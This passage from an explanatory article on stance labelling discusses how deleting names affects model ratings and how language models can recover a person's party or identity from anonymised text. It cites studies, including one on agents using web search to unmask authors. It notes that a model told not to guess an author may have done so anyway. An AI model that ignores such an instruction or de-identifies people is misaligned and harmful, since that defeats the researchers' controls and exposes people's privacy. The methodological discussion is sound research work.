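The gains were smaller in a more ordinary test, in which the researchers used embeddings to rate 1,600 machine-written summaries by their similarity to human-written ones, then compared the ratings with people's. Deleting names raised the rank correlation for 13 of 14 models, from 0.262 to 0.344 for all-mpnet-base-v2 but only from 0.366 to 0.382 for text-embedding-3-large. The exception was voyage-3-lite, for which the correlation fell from 0.359 to 0.322. Deleting names also makes a summary that credits a remark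 to the wrong person look correct.

Manchanda and Shivaswamy recommend deleting names only when the task isn't about the people named. Albert Einstein's name matters in an article about him, but a fictional character called James could just as well be called Michael. Classifying stance towards a policy is closer to the second case, unless the text expresses its stance through a person, as in "I agree with Keller about the tanks".

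### Recovering the person from the rest of the text

A language model's wide knowledge also makes anonymisation less secure. A small classifier may have seen the phrase "Foreign Minister [PERSON]" in training, but a large model can work out who held the office at the time. It may also recognise the politician from a slogan, a policy or a turn of phrase.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, show that a model can infer a person's party from little explicit information. They gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B posts by American users of Debate.org and Reddit, and asked whether each author was a Republican or a Democrat. Many of the posts were about subjects such as religion, science or music. The table gives GPT-4o's macro-F1 scores; guessing would score 0.5. The scores for whole users are based on the texts the model was most confident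 about.

| Texts | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One non-political text | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| A user's non-political texts | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| A user's political texts | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The models still did well after the researchers removed more of the posts that might contain political content. The Reddit users were easier cases than average, because the researchers picked people whose comments were popular in a strongly conservative or strongly Democratic forum.

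The first row is the most relevant to someone labelling stance one sentence at a time, and there the model does only modestly better than guessing. A parliamentary speech or a full interview has a political subject and gives the model much more information. In the British debates, a speaker's party predicted votes better than the speech did, so a model that infers only the party, and not who the speaker is, still recovers much of what masking was meant to hide.

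Politicians should be easier to identify than Reddit users, because their statements are public and may appear word for word in a model's pre-training data. A model with web access could also search for a quotation. *AgentDoxx* (2026) examines how AI agents use web searches to identify the people behind anonymised texts.

Nobody seems to have measured how often a model can name the politician behind an anonymised statement. The closest evidence comes from the Spanish researchers, who searched the anonymised posts for phrases that would fit only some of the leaders, such as statements made on behalf of the government. They found such phrases in 46% of the posts and say that their search missed more of them than it found.

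In the same study, Abascal's posts averaged −0.35 when no author was named, compared with 0.47 for Sánchez's and 0.28 for Feijóo's. His lower score may reflect what the posts said, or the model may have identified him as the author. The prompt told the model not to guess the author, but its answers don't show whether it did so anyway.

A researcher could test this directly on the same 1,075 posts by asking the model which of the three leaders wrote each anonymised post. Always answering "Sánchez" would be right 47% of the time, so only a clearly higher score would show that the model can identify the authors from the anonymised text.

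Even then, a model may be able to identify an author without using that identity to label stance. To check, the researcher could rewrite the posts to remove the remaining clues without changing their stance, and see whether the labels change. If they change mainly for posts whose author the model had guessed correctly, masking the names alone was not enough.
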